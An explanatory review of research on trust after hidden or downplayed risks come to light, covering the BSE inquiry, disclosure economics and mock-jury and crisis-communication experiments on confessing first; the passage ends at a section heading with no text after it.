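# Trust after hidden or downplayed risks come to light: what the research shows

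## Disclosure, discovery and silence: what the studies compare

Organisations often learn of a danger in their products or policies well before the public does. Researchers in economics, psychology, communication and finance have studied how much trust an organisation loses when people find out that it hid or played down the danger, and whether it would have kept more trust by announcing the bad news itself.

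BSE, or "mad cow disease", is a fatal brain disease that spread through British cattle from the 1980s. For years ministers and officials told the public that beef was safe to eat. Then, on 20 March 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably passed to humans, in whom it causes a fatal illness called variant CJD. The BSE Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) that over 80 people, most of them young, had died or were thought to be dying. It also concluded that the public had felt betrayed in 1996, and that BSE had damaged confidence in government statements about risk.

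The same inquiry cleared the government of lying. Officials had believed that the risk to humans was remote, and they had worried about an alarmist over-reaction. The inquiry called their campaign of reassurance "a mistake". People felt betrayed even though, on the inquiry's account, the government had mostly believed what it was telling them.

### Trust and its neighbours

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect that party to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Trust in this sense is a state of mind that comes before any risky act.

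Trusting someone is also different from finding them predictable. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. Employees can predict his reaction, so they keep bad news to themselves.

Nor does cooperation prove trust. A person may go along with someone they distrust because outside controls make betrayal unlikely, or because they have no alternative. A family that keeps buying beef because it is the cheapest meat in the shop may think very little of the ministry's assurances, so steady sales are weak evidence of trust. (Falling sales are ambiguous too. Customers may avoid a product precisely because they believe the company that warned them about it.)

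Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in the other party that warrant trust. Earlier writers listed many such qualities, and Mayer and colleagues reduce them to three.

- Ability, which later writers usually call competence, is skill within a particular domain. A good engineer need not be a good negotiator.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the other party wants to do good to the person who trusts it, profit aside.
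- Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. People judge it partly by whether deeds match words.

A hidden risk can damage each of the three separately. *Softening the Blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) gives two examples. A company that recalls a whole product line because of a manufacturing fault looks incompetent, while a bank that sells shares in a company it knows is about to fail looks dishonest. A firm that hides a fault of its own looks both incompetent and dishonest, and a single "trust" score may not show which impression lowered trust.

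This model may not carry over to companies and governments. Mayer and colleagues built it for two specific people in a workplace, and their paper offers propositions for others to test. One is that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before the parties have much direct experience of each other's goodwill. Most members of the public never get past that stage with a drug company or a ministry, so by extrapolation integrity would be especially important there. Fennis and Stroebe, who do apply the model to companies, expect benevolence to matter less in commercial dealings. That seems reasonable for a used car but less so for medicine or food, where a customer's safety depends partly on whether the seller cares about it.

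Credibility is how believable an audience judges a source to be. In the Yale studies of persuasion from the early 1950s, which Mayer and colleagues summarise, it consisted of expertise and the absence of a motive to lie. Someone can find one statement from a company credible and still be unwilling to depend on the company. Reputation is the overall evaluation of an organisation that its audiences share. It exists before the crisis and covers matters, such as product quality and treatment of staff, that have little to do with candour.

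### Hiding a risk, playing it down, and being wrong about it

Concealment means withholding a known risk from people who would want to know about it. Downplaying means disclosing the risk but making it seem smaller than the speaker believes it is. Sincere but mistaken reassurance means giving an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong. Telling the three apart requires knowing both what the speaker believed at the time and what the speaker told the public.

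The BSE case involved disclosure, discovery and silence. Lord Phillips, quoted in The Independent's *Public misled over BSE*, said officials covered up the epidemic for the first six months after the disease was discovered. After that, he said, "there was no concealment of information", but the public never got a balanced picture of the risk.

According to the BSE Inquiry, after the concealment ended, the government still did not tell the public that its view of how likely BSE was to spread to humans had changed. It did not hide the growing evidence against the reassuring theory that BSE would behave like scrapie, an older disease of sheep, so scientists who followed the literature could have worked out the change, but ordinary shoppers could not.

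Officials considered beef safe because slaughterhouses cut out the parts most likely to carry infection. Some reassurances also left this condition out, so people took them to mean that BSE could not infect humans at all. The public did not hear that some people might have caught the disease before the precaution began.

John Gummer, the agriculture minister who offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras, gave a speech whose headline message, according to The Independent, was that beef was "perfectly safe". The detail was that experts had concluded the risk to humans was "remote". An official who believes the risk is remote but announces that beef is perfectly safe is downplaying the risk slightly. If Gummer had said the risk was probably remote and explained what the government was doing in case that was wrong, he would have been just as mistaken about the odds, but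 people would have had an accurate idea of what the government knew.

The BSE Inquiry's explanation for the gap was that officials were themselves calm about the science but "did not trust the public to adopt as sanguine an attitude", according to a passage of its report quoted in The Independent. This silence did practical harm long before anyone felt betrayed. The people who had to carry out and enforce the precautions did not hear about the possible danger to humans either, and the inquiry found that the widespread belief that beef was safe affected how rigorously they did the work.

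Audiences rarely see the files an inquiry can examine, so they have to guess what the speaker believed. Fennis and Stroebe suggest that when an outsider reveals damaging information, people infer that the company was trying to withhold it and must have thought it very serious. If so, an honest mistake can look like a cover-up once someone else exposes it.

None of this shows how the public would have reacted to a frank warning in 1990. Trust might have held up better in 1996, but beef sales might also have collapsed six years sooner, over a risk that most experts then thought remote. A single case has no comparison group, which is the main reason to turn to experiments.

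### Three outcomes, of which most experiments compare two

A firm with bad news can disclose it or stay silent, and if it stays silent, somebody may find out later or nobody ever will.

Most of the experimental literature concerns disclosure and discovery. Its central idea is "stealing thunder", which *Weathering the crisis* (2016) describes as an organisation releasing information about a crisis before the media get hold of it. The first experiment by Fennis and Stroebe uses a simple version of the usual design. They gave 65 students at a Dutch university a made-up newspaper article about a fictitious drug company, AescuMed, whose cholesterol drug could cause headaches. About half the students read that the company had announced the side effect at its own press conference, while the rest read that an outside agency had discovered and exposed it. All the students could then order a free health-check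 CD-ROM from the company. In the self-disclosure group, 20 of 34 ordered it, compared with 4 of 31 in the other group.

The difference is striking, but every student in the experiment learned about the headaches. No group read a version in which AescuMed's side effect stayed secret, so the result doesn't show whether the company should have called the press conference. Larger experiments often have the same gap. *Should the shady steal thunder?*, with 273 Dutch participants, varied the firm's earlier reputation and the type of crisis, and *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication* (2021) varied how transparent the firm was and how well it followed up. Both compared firms that confessed with firms that someone else exposed.

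In an invented example, people rate their trust in a company at 7 out of 10 when they know of no problem, 5 after it confesses to one, and 3 after a journalist exposes it. An experiment comparing confession with exposure would measure the gap between 5 and 3 and correctly show that confessing is better for trust. An executive deciding whether to disclose the problem is also considering the 7, which the company keeps if the problem stays hidden.

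Some studies do include a third group, which never learns of the damaging information. In the mock-trial experiments of Kipling Williams and colleagues, as Fennis and Stroebe describe them, some jurors heard the damaging evidence from the defendant's own side, some heard it from the prosecution, and some did not hear it at all. A 1992 study by Baldwin made the same comparison with a politician running for re-election. When the politician disclosed the scandal himself, participants liked him and were willing to vote for him almost as much as people who had read of no scandal. Disclosing it himself recovered most of the lost support, but he would have been slightly better off if the scandal had stayed secret.

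The no-scandal group can reasonably stand in for successful silence because voters can't distinguish a politician with a well-hidden scandal from one without a scandal. But the comparison makes silence look better than it is, for two reasons. The experiment ends after a few minutes, whereas a real secret can come out at any time. Also, people who know a firm has information may become suspicious when it says nothing, a possibility that economists have modelled in detail.

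The case for disclosure therefore depends heavily on how likely discovery is, and economic theory can be used to work out how likely it must be before disclosure is the better choice. Fennis and Stroebe think the biggest factor in a company's decision is probably its confidence that it can keep the problem hidden, and they call such estimates "notoriously unreliable". Legal advice, like overconfidence, may discourage disclosure. *How to tell the crisis* describes a well-established tension between crisis managers, who urge quick and full disclosure, and legal counsel, with organisations often hesitating or staying silent for fear of the legal and social consequences.

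Evidence from real companies does not easily fill the gap, because researchers have no data on risks that stay hidden. Trust is also only part of what is at stake. An earlier warning about beef would have been useful to the people eating it, whatever its effect on the government's reputation.

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, now face the same choice, because they learn about severe risks from internal tests that outsiders often cannot repeat or inspect. Incidents involving their systems are already on record, and people inside and outside these companies want to know whether being open about such risks reduces trust or protects it.

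### How the studies measure an effect

Researchers commonly report experimental results as a correlation-type effect size, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no correlation. In the AescuMed experiment, 59% of one group and 13% of the other ordered the CD-ROM, an *r* of about 0.48. When two groups are similar in size and the yes-or-no outcome is not too lopsided, *r* is close to the gap between the two percentages, here 46 points. Psychologists usually treat 0.1 as small, 0.3 as medium and 0.5 as large. With only 65 students, the estimate is imprecise (a standard approximation gives a range from about 0.26 to 0.64), and it describes only the difference between confession and exposure.

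Financial researchers look at share prices instead. In an event study, they estimate the abnormal return, which is the part of a share's movement that the market as a whole does not explain, often over several days and many firms. Suppose a company's shares fall 6% on the day a newspaper reveals a hidden defect, while the market falls 1%. If the shares normally move 1.2 times as much as the market, they should have fallen 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −4.8%. For a company worth £10 billion, that is a loss of £480 million.

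Investors are also pricing in fines and lawsuits, so the £480 million is not yet a measure of lost trust. If those come to £300 million, researchers call the remaining £180 million the reputational penalty. Even this penalty reflects what investors expect to lose, which may differ a good deal from what customers feel.

The third method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in a similar group that the news did not affect. Suppose the share of people who trust their food officials falls from 70% to 50% in one country after a scandal, and from 65% to 60% in a neighbouring country over the same months. Trust fell by 20 points in the first country and 5 in the second, so the estimated effect of the scandal is 15 points. This estimate is right only if trust would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the scandal. It is too low if the scandal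 also made people in the neighbouring country suspicious of their own officials, an effect known as spillover, because the scandal then caused part of the 5-point fall.

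## When theory predicts that a firm will disclose bad news

Economists showed in the early 1980s that, under certain conditions, a firm that hides a danger does no better than one that announces it, even if nobody ever finds out, because customers treat silence itself as bad news. The standard versions of this argument, which economists call "unravelling", come from Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*.

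### How silence unravels

Suppose firms' products are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100, where a very low number might mean a dangerous defect. Each firm knows its product's quality and can either prove it at no cost or say nothing, but it cannot lie. At first, customers assume that a silent firm's product is average and value it at 50.

Every firm above 50 then gains by proving its quality. Once those firms have disclosed, the silent ones range from 0 to 50, so customers value a silent firm at 25. Firms between 25 and 50 now gain by disclosing too, which lowers the value of a silent firm to 12.5. This value keeps halving until only the very worst firm has no reason to disclose, and customers assume that any silent firm is of the lowest quality.

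Customers can work out the end result without going through these rounds. Grossman's example is a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. A buyer who sees no label can conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". Likewise, "at least six" means exactly six. The reasoning also applies to downplaying. If a drug company announces that fewer than one patient in ten suffers a side effect, a buyer who reasons this way will assume that the true figure is just under one in ten.

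The prediction doesn't depend on competition or reputation. Grossman chose a monopolist whose customers buy from him only once, because such a seller has the strongest incentive to mislead. Customers don't need past experience with him to interpret his silence, because they can work out what kind of seller would profit from saying nothing.

In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data about his product, any of which he can withhold but not misreport. The buyer assumes that whatever is missing is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything that matters to the purchase. Milgrom also looked at a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Some bad news stays hidden in this case, even though the buyer knows what the salesman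 is doing.

### What has to be true for the argument to work

Unravelling requires that customers can check what the firm tells them and that they know the firm has the information. Grossman warned that his result also fails when disclosure is costly, and the risk of lawsuits makes admitting bad news costly in much the same way as the need for expensive proof does.

Customers also need some idea of what to ask. Grossman notes in a footnote that a house can have so many possible defects that a buyer may not know which to ask about. A seller's silence about a defect cannot make a buyer suspicious if the buyer has never thought of that defect. This is a serious limitation of the theory for new technologies, where the firm may be the only one that has thought of the danger.

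Grossman concluded that the law need not require disclosure where it costs nothing. He thought very broad disclosure laws could even backfire, because firms that fear lawsuits hide important facts among irrelevant ones. But he asked readers to treat his conclusion with "extreme caution" where disclosure is costly, and it is costly in most of the cases that end in a public scandal.

### When nobody knows what the firm knows

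Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In his model, investors cannot be sure that a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and look like one with no news. Milgrom's model had assumed that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he left the case where the buyer cannot for others to explore.

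An example, with numbers that are not Dye's, shows how much difference this makes. There are 100 firms with qualities spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each has a one-half chance of knowing its own quality. A firm that doesn't know its quality cannot prove that it doesn't know. Customers value a silent firm at *t*. A firm that knows its quality will disclose it if it is above *t* and stay silent if it is below.

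The silent firms are then a mixture. About 50 of them are ignorant, with an average quality of 50. Another *t*/2 are hiding something, with an average quality of *t*/2. Customers value silence correctly when *t* equals the average of the whole group:

*t* = (50 × 50 + *t*/2 × *t*/2) / (50 + *t*/2)

This simplifies to *t*²/200 + *t* − 50 = 0, which gives a *t* of about 41. Unravelling starts but stops at that point, so firms that know they are above 41 disclose and those that know they are below it keep quiet.

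Of the 100 firms, about 29 disclose, 21 hide bad news and 50 have no information to disclose. Customers can't tell which silent firms are hiding something, so they value them all at 41, the correct average for the group. This overvalues the firms hiding bad news, which are worth about 21 on average. Their concealment also lowers the valuation of the uninformed firms, which are worth 50 on average.

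Greater certainty about what firms know increases disclosure less than one might expect. If customers are 90% sure that a firm knows its own quality, firms with quality below about 24 stay silent. At 99%, the threshold is about 9. The firms that stay silent are always those with the worst news, which customers would most want to hear.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a more recent theoretical paper, extends the point to any speaker whose knowledge is in doubt. A witness who says nothing useful may be hiding something or may not know the answer. The paper's opening example is Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general, whose motives were still unclear some ten years later.

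A firm is therefore under more pressure to disclose when outsiders know it has checked for a problem. If the public knows that a company ran a safety test, silence about the result is more suspicious than if the test were secret.

### When nobody can check what the firm says

Economists call statements "cheap talk" when they are free to make and impossible to verify. If a firm always wants customers to think as well of it as possible, customers learn nothing from its cheap talk, because every firm would use whatever words improved their opinion of it.

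Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that one side can still convey some information to the other if their interests partly overlap. Suppose a product's danger can be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a regulator wants precautions that match it exactly. The company also wants precautions to rise with the danger, but it wants them 10 points looser than the regulator does. Each side dislikes precautions that are stricter or looser than its own ideal.

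The regulator cannot trust an exact figure from this company, because the company would understate the danger. But the company can credibly make a vaguer statement, that the danger is below 70 or above 70. The regulator responds with precautions of 35 if told it is below and 85 if told it is above, the midpoint of each range. A company whose danger is exactly 70 would like precautions of 60, which is 25 points from either response, so it has no preference between the two statements. A company with less danger prefers to say it is below 70, and one with more prefers to say it is above, so neither has a reason to lie.

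The warning narrows the danger to a range of 30 points, while the reassurance narrows it only to a range of 70. The statement against the company's interest is therefore more informative, even though nobody can check either one. As interests diverge, the company's statements carry less information, and they carry none once it wants precautions that are 25 or more points looser.

Grossman suggested that a seller can offer a warranty when buyers can't check quality themselves. A buyer may be unable to check how well a manufacturer has built a car, but anyone can see whether it breaks down, so the seller can promise to pay the buyer if it does. Buyers who are offered less than a full warranty will conclude that the seller is hiding something. In principle, a company could back its safety claims the same way, by promising to compensate anyone its product harms. The promise is worth something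 only if victims can trace the harm to the product and the company can afford to pay.

### Real audiences are too trusting of silence

The theory so far assumes that customers draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in a laboratory game. A sender with private information could disclose it or keep quiet, and a receiver then had to act on whatever the sender had revealed.

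Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so full unravelling did not happen. Both sides also reported their beliefs. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders whose beliefs made withholding look worthwhile tended to withhold more.

A small group of trusting customers is enough to keep some bad news hidden. In the earlier example where all firms know their quality, imagine that a quarter of customers always value a silent firm at 50 while the rest reason correctly. If the price reflects the average customer's valuation, firms with quality below 20 now stay silent. If half the customers are trusting, firms below about 33 stay silent.

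A laboratory game leaves out the journalists, analysts and regulators whose job is to be suspicious of companies, and they may partly offset the public's trust. But the experiment suggests that repeated feedback helps, and the public gets very little of it, since people rarely learn which of the companies that stayed silent had something to hide.

### When candour pays

If audiences don't punish silence enough to make a firm disclose bad news, the threat of exposure has to provide the incentive. Simple arithmetic gives a rule for how likely exposure must be.

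Let *S* be what the firm loses if it announces the danger itself, and *C* what it loses if someone else exposes the concealment. The revelation probability, *p*, is the chance of that exposure within the period the firm cares about. The discount for delay, *d*, is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much less a later loss matters to the firm than the same loss today.

A firm that discloses loses *S* for certain. A firm that stays silent has an expected loss of *p* × *d* × *C*. Candour pays when the second figure is larger, which means when

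*p* > *S* / (*dC*)

Suppose self-disclosure would cost a company £10 million and *d* is 0.9. If exposure would cost £13 million, disclosing pays only when the chance of exposure is above about 0.85. If exposure would cost £40 million, it pays when the chance is above about 0.28.

| Loss if exposed (*C*), with *S* = £10 million | Threshold when *d* = 0.9 | Threshold when *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| £13 million | 0.85 | above 1, so candour never pays |
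| £20 million | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| £40 million | 0.28 | 0.50 |

A discount of 0.5 is not extreme, since a firm that discounts the future by 10% a year reaches it when it expects exposure in six or seven years.

The advice to confess first therefore depends on how much worse exposure is for the firm than confession, and a modest difference may not be enough to justify confessing. The experiments with companies that announce their own crises address how large the difference is in practice.

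A firm also has more reason to disclose bad news when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of revealing it, independently of the others. The chance of a leak is then about 10% with five people, 33% with twenty and 87% with a hundred. Twenty people would be enough to make disclosure worthwhile when *C* is £40 million, but nearly a hundred would be needed when *C* is £13 million. These figures are only a rough guide, because real leaks are not independent and one resignation can prompt others.

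The rule assumes that a silent firm loses nothing until it is exposed. If the firm already loses an amount *N* because customers are suspicious of its silence, and would lose a further *C* on exposure, the threshold falls to (*S* − *N*)/(*dC*). With *N* at £4 million and *C* at £40 million, it drops from 0.28 to 0.17. If *N* is as large as *S*, the firm should disclose even when exposure is impossible, which matches Grossman and Milgrom's result. The experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that *N* is often smaller than *S*.

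A firm can also delay disclosure. *Not Only What But also When*, a theoretical paper on the timing of disclosure, gives a reason to wait, because investors in its model interpret later disclosures more favourably. Managers who care more about the short-term share price, for example because they are about to issue new shares or debt, are more likely to disclose early. But the model is about what managers choose to tell investors, and a hidden danger may be injuring people while the firm waits. If *C* grows by 20% a year while the firm discounts by 10%, the present cost of exposure rises by 8% with each year of delay.

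### What the firm has to lose

*C* has an upper limit. In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed the "judgment proof" problem. A party that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it, because any loss beyond its assets falls on someone else. The same reasoning applies to disclosure.

Suppose a company worth £40 million hides a danger that could do £400 million of damage, and confessing would cost it £10 million. If it had to pay for all the damage on exposure, confessing would be worthwhile when the chance of exposure was above 0.028. Because it can lose only £40 million, the threshold is ten times higher, at 0.28. If confessing would cost £38 million, nearly all the company is worth, the threshold rises above 1, so the company does better to stay silent however likely exposure is.

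A firm can lose future profits as well as physical assets. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises a 1981 model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers charge more than their marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, and keep quality high because cheating would put their future profits at risk. A profitable firm with a long future therefore has a higher cap on *C* than a struggling one with the same factories. The cap matters most where a product could do far more damage than its maker is worth, as may be true of some frontier AI systems.

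The rule describes the firm's interest, not its duty. Suppose a drug company has an *S* of £10 million, a *C* of £13 million and a one-half chance of exposure. Its expected loss from silence is £5.85 million, so silence saves it a little over £4 million. Patients who would have stopped taking the drug if they had known about the danger affect this calculation only through the lawsuits and lost sales they might cause later. The company may well owe them a warning regardless of its chance of getting caught.

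## Mock-jury and persuasion experiments on confessing first

Psychologists first used simulated trials to study how much more damage exposure does than confession. Trial lawyers had long advised each other to mention the worst fact about their own client before the other side could, which they called stealing the opponent's thunder. In *Stealing thunder*, Nguyen, Guyer and Fabrigar (2021) quote a warning to lawyers from a 1992 manual: "If you don't divulge the information, your opponent will, with twice the impact."

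The advice to confess first makes sense in a courtroom. The prosecutor often has the damaging evidence already and the trial will soon be over, so the probability of revelation and the discount factor for delay are both close to 1. Confessing is then the better choice if exposure would do even slightly more harm than a confession. A company with a secret is rarely so sure that someone else will reveal it.

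### The first mock trials

Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, tested the lawyers' advice on American college students. In the first experiment, 257 students read or heard one of three versions of an assault trial. According to Struthers and McMinn (2012), in *The Effects of Thunder, Stereotyping, and Cognitive Load on Impression Formation*, the damaging fact was that the defendant had two earlier convictions for the same crime. In one version nobody mentioned the convictions, in another the prosecutor did, and in the third the defence lawyer mentioned them before the prosecutor repeated them.

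The second experiment used a negligence suit against a company that had exposed a man to asbestos. The 148 students heard damaging evidence about the plaintiff's key witness from the company's lawyer, from the witness himself, or not at all.

In both trials, the damaging evidence had significantly less effect when the side it hurt had volunteered it. Students judged the assault defendant less guilty if his own lawyer had mentioned the convictions first, even though they then heard about them twice. Silence still worked best where it was possible. Kotowski (2004) found the same order in the courtroom and political studies reviewed in *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information*. People were most persuasive when nobody mentioned the bad news, less persuasive when they confessed it, and least persuasive when someone else exposed them.

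### Excuses, exposed tactics and inattentive jurors

Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, asked whether a speaker has to play down an admission for it to help. In the softened version, which Kotowski quotes, a defendant admitted having a couple of drinks before driving but added that he had not been drunk and had felt safe to drive. The admission helped him with mock jurors even without the excuse. It also helped whether or not the opposing lawyer later mentioned the drinking.

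Kotowski reads the same experiment as showing that the softened admission worked better, but when he added excuses to his own scenarios, they made almost no difference. In a scenario about dating, the speaker was less persuasive with the excuse, scoring about 54 on a 100-point scale compared with 62 without it, but this was one significant result among many tests and may well be chance. These experiments give a company little reason to think it must play down what it admits.

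The advantage of confessing first disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the defence had used the tactic on them. Companies face a similar risk, because a journalist can point out that a firm published its bad news the day before an investigation was due to appear.

The effect may also depend on how carefully people listen. In *How Processing Resources Shape the Influence of Stealing Thunder on Mock-Juror Verdicts*, Howard, Brewer and Williams (2006) varied how easily mock jurors could follow the case. Struthers and McMinn describe the harder version as a quiet, fast recording with more complex words. Volunteering the evidence reduced guilty verdicts only among jurors who could not process the case thoroughly. They seem to have relied on the speaker's apparent credibility, which jurors who could weigh the arguments had less need to do.

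If this holds outside the laboratory, confession should help a company more with people who skim the news than with regulators who read the whole file. But the evidence is mixed. An unpublished 1995 experiment by Ondrus and Williams, which Kotowski describes, found that confession had a larger effect when people were not mentally busy.

### Why confessing might help

People tend to trust speakers who go against their own interest. Kotowski retells a story from the psychologist Robert Cialdini about a waiter who told customers that the dish they had ordered was not very good that night and suggested a slightly cheaper one. Customers decided he was on their side, so they ordered more and tipped him better. A defendant who volunteers a conviction may gain credibility in the same way.

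Confessing first may also change what people think of the bad news itself. Dolnik and colleagues found that mock jurors reinterpreted volunteered evidence as less damaging. A juror might reason that a man who mentions his own conviction so readily can't have done anything very serious.

In 1968 the psychologist Timothy Brock proposed commodity theory, the idea that people value information more when it is hard to get. By this theory, a fact that someone tried to keep secret would seem more important than the same fact freely given. Struthers and McMinn report that in a 1998 study by Ondrus, journalists found the story of a politician who owed $300,000 in child support less interesting when he had revealed the debt himself. When Ondrus asked participants to write up the story, however, they wrote longer articles about the politician who had confessed.

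These explanations are compatible, and the experiments separate them only partly. If confession works by increasing credibility, statistically controlling for credibility should shrink the effect. Williams and colleagues' analysis supported this, but Dolnik and colleagues' did not. Kotowski blames crude measurement. Williams and colleagues, for example, combined ratings of how trustworthy, well prepared and convincing the speaker was into a single score, which mixes honesty with skill. He also notes that confession could work in several ways at once, in which case removing one would leave much of the effect in place.

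The finding about exposed tactics is more helpful because it fits the self-interest explanation better than commodity theory. Once jurors know that a confession was a tactic, it no longer looks like a sacrifice, which would explain why it loses its advantage. Commodity theory would not predict that loss, since the evidence is no more secret than before.

Kotowski had 180 students each read three short scenarios and found that confessing first had almost no effect. In two of the scenarios, exposure by someone else did not significantly lower the ratings, so there was no clear drop for a confession to reduce. In the third, a man applying to be a bank teller had been fired from an earlier job for stealing. His credibility was 4.66 on a seven-point scale when nobody mentioned the theft and 3.44 when someone else revealed it. Four versions of a confession scored between 3.78 and 4.06, and only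 the highest was significantly better than exposure. Kotowski suspects that his 25-page questionnaire bored the students, since 33 of them left many items blank.

Struthers and McMinn list three studies of dating that also found no significant advantage in being the first to tell the other person the bad news, which was alcoholism, herpes or HIV. In *The Effects of Prior Knowledge and Stealing Thunder on Interpersonal Social Attraction*, Kathrine Williams (2011) had 120 people meet someone face to face who had something negative to reveal. Participants heard it from that person, from the experimenter or not at all. The results mostly contradicted her predictions, though she thought poor execution and unreliable measures might be responsible. Much of this work stayed in theses and unpublished papers, so people who read only the journals will probably overestimate how reliable the effect is.

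### Vague confessions and detailed ones

Nguyen and colleagues ran four studies to test whether a vague confession can earn credit for honesty without revealing the embarrassing details. They give the example of George W. Bush, who admitted to past problems with drinking, presumably to soften later news about a drink-driving conviction.

Their first study compared general and specific confessions with exposure by a third party. The second added a moderately specific confession, the third varied how serious the offence was, and the fourth examined possible mechanisms. The most detailed confessions worked best, reducing the damage to both the confessor's perceived honesty and people's overall opinion of him. General and moderately specific confessions gave weak and limited protection, and the researchers found no evidence that either improved overall opinion.

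A company that admits to "some issues" may therefore alert everyone to the problem and get little credit for it. Commodity theory predicts this result because a vague confession keeps the valuable details secret, and the self-interest explanation predicts it because a vague confession harms the speaker less, so the result does not show which mechanism is at work.

Detail is hard to provide early in a crisis, when the organisation may not yet know what happened. An early figure that turns out to be wrong can look like an attempt to mislead.

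### Six experiments, including the ones that failed

Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, looked for something a confessor could offer when the facts are still uncertain. They tested whether it helps to explain why one decided to speak or how one found the problem.

In their main experiment, 201 Canadian undergraduates read about a politician called Brian Wallace who campaigned against corruption. His team had accepted money from a donor on a prohibited list. The students learned this either from a committee that oversees donations or from Wallace. In some versions he added that he did not want to break the public's trust, or that his team had found the donation through an extensive investigation. Every version said he had returned the money. The students rated him from 1 to 9.

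| Version | Trustworthiness | Expertise | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee reveals the donation | 3.76 | 4.66 | 4.34 |
| Wallace confesses | 4.75 | 5.40 | 4.90 |
| Wallace confesses and says why | 5.63 | 6.24 | 5.75 |
| Wallace confesses and says how he found out | 5.73 | 6.08 | 5.66 |

The plain confession significantly improved trustworthiness and expertise, but its effect on credibility could have been chance.

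Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues then pooled this experiment with five others from their files, some of which had not found significant benefits from the explanations. The six experiments had 1,573 participants, all students in Canada or Spain, and some replaced the politician with a doctor whose patient had suffered complications after surgery. Including the weaker results makes this better evidence than a single successful experiment.

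A plain confession improved perceived trustworthiness (*r* = 0.13), credibility (*r* = 0.09) and expertise (*r* = 0.08) compared with exposure by a third party. All three effects were statistically significant, and they did not differ detectably between the doctor and the politician. The larger gain in trustworthiness fits the idea that confession mainly makes people look honest.

These figures are much smaller than the 0.48 from the AescuMed experiment, but they are not directly comparable with it. Wallace gained about one point in trustworthiness by confessing. The paper gives an *r* of 0.14 for this effect, but its standard errors imply about 0.26 when one compares only the two groups behind that gain. On the same basis, the pooled effect on trustworthiness would be roughly 0.25, about half the AescuMed figure.

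Explaining the confession increased trustworthiness further and credibility slightly, but did not increase expertise in the pooled data. Explaining why the confessor was speaking worked about as well as explaining how he had found the problem, and giving both explanations was no better than giving one. Neither explanation revealed anything new about the offence, so commodity theory does not obviously predict the benefit. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues suggest that the explanations may make the affair seem less secretive.

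They also write that explaining the confession "roughly doubled" the gain in trustworthiness, because they report an *r* of 0.13 for both confessing and adding the reason. That is probably a mistake. The test statistic, which measures a difference relative to its uncertainty, was 6.97 for confessing and 3.61 for adding the reason. If the groups were similar in size, the second effect should be about half as large as the first. A sentence or two of explanation would then raise the total gain by about half, which is still worthwhile.

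Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that explaining why one confessed helps only if the reason is flattering. A company that confesses because an employee threatened to go to the press would gain nothing by saying so. The researchers also note that the accusations in their experiments were fairly certain to be true, and that someone facing a weak accusation might do better, at least for a while, to deny it.

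As in the AescuMed experiment, every participant learned of the offence, so these are gains over exposure and not over silence.

### Confessing what might have stayed hidden

If confession works because it looks like a sacrifice, it should earn more credit when nobody was about to find out. Krylova, Longacre and Phillips tested this with job interviews in *Applicants with a Tarnished Past* (2018). Participants read about applicants who had done something wrong in the past. The applicants either accepted responsibility or blamed others, and their secret was either unlikely to come out or about to be exposed.

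In one study, applicants who accepted responsibility when discovery was unlikely received higher trust ratings than those who blamed others when discovery was imminent. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite this study as evidence that confessions earn more credibility when discovery is unlikely. But the applicants differed in whether they accepted responsibility as well as in how likely discovery was, so accepting responsibility could account for the whole difference. Kotowski also varied whether readers of his scenarios knew that someone else could reveal the bad news, and this had no significant effect on any of his measures.

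Confessing was somewhat more effective than apologising after an allegation, yet it did not make participants more willing to hire the applicant.

If a firm earns extra credit for confessing something that was unlikely to be discovered, its cost of confessing, *S*, is smaller. Suppose *S* falls from £10 million to £7 million, while exposure would cost £40 million and *d* is 0.9. Confessing then becomes financially worthwhile when the chance of exposure is above 19%, rather than 28%. A firm that puts its chance of exposure at 5% would still do better financially to stay silent.

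## Experiments with companies that announce their own crises

Mock trials and stories about politicians give only limited evidence of how much worse it is for a company to be exposed than to confess, because a company's audience is largely customers, who can leave without deciding whether it is guilty. From 2003, researchers in crisis communication ran similar experiments with companies and other organisations.

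Arpan and Pompper (2003) studied confession as a way for organisations to deal with journalists, and Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen followed with another study in 2005. Claeys (2012) reports in *The Impact of the Content and Timing of Organizational Crisis Communication* that in both studies, organisations that broke their own bad news seemed more credible than those that waited for someone else to break it. In the 2005 study, confession also made the crisis seem less severe, apparently because people found the organisation more credible.

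### A polluted river and a dishonest insurer

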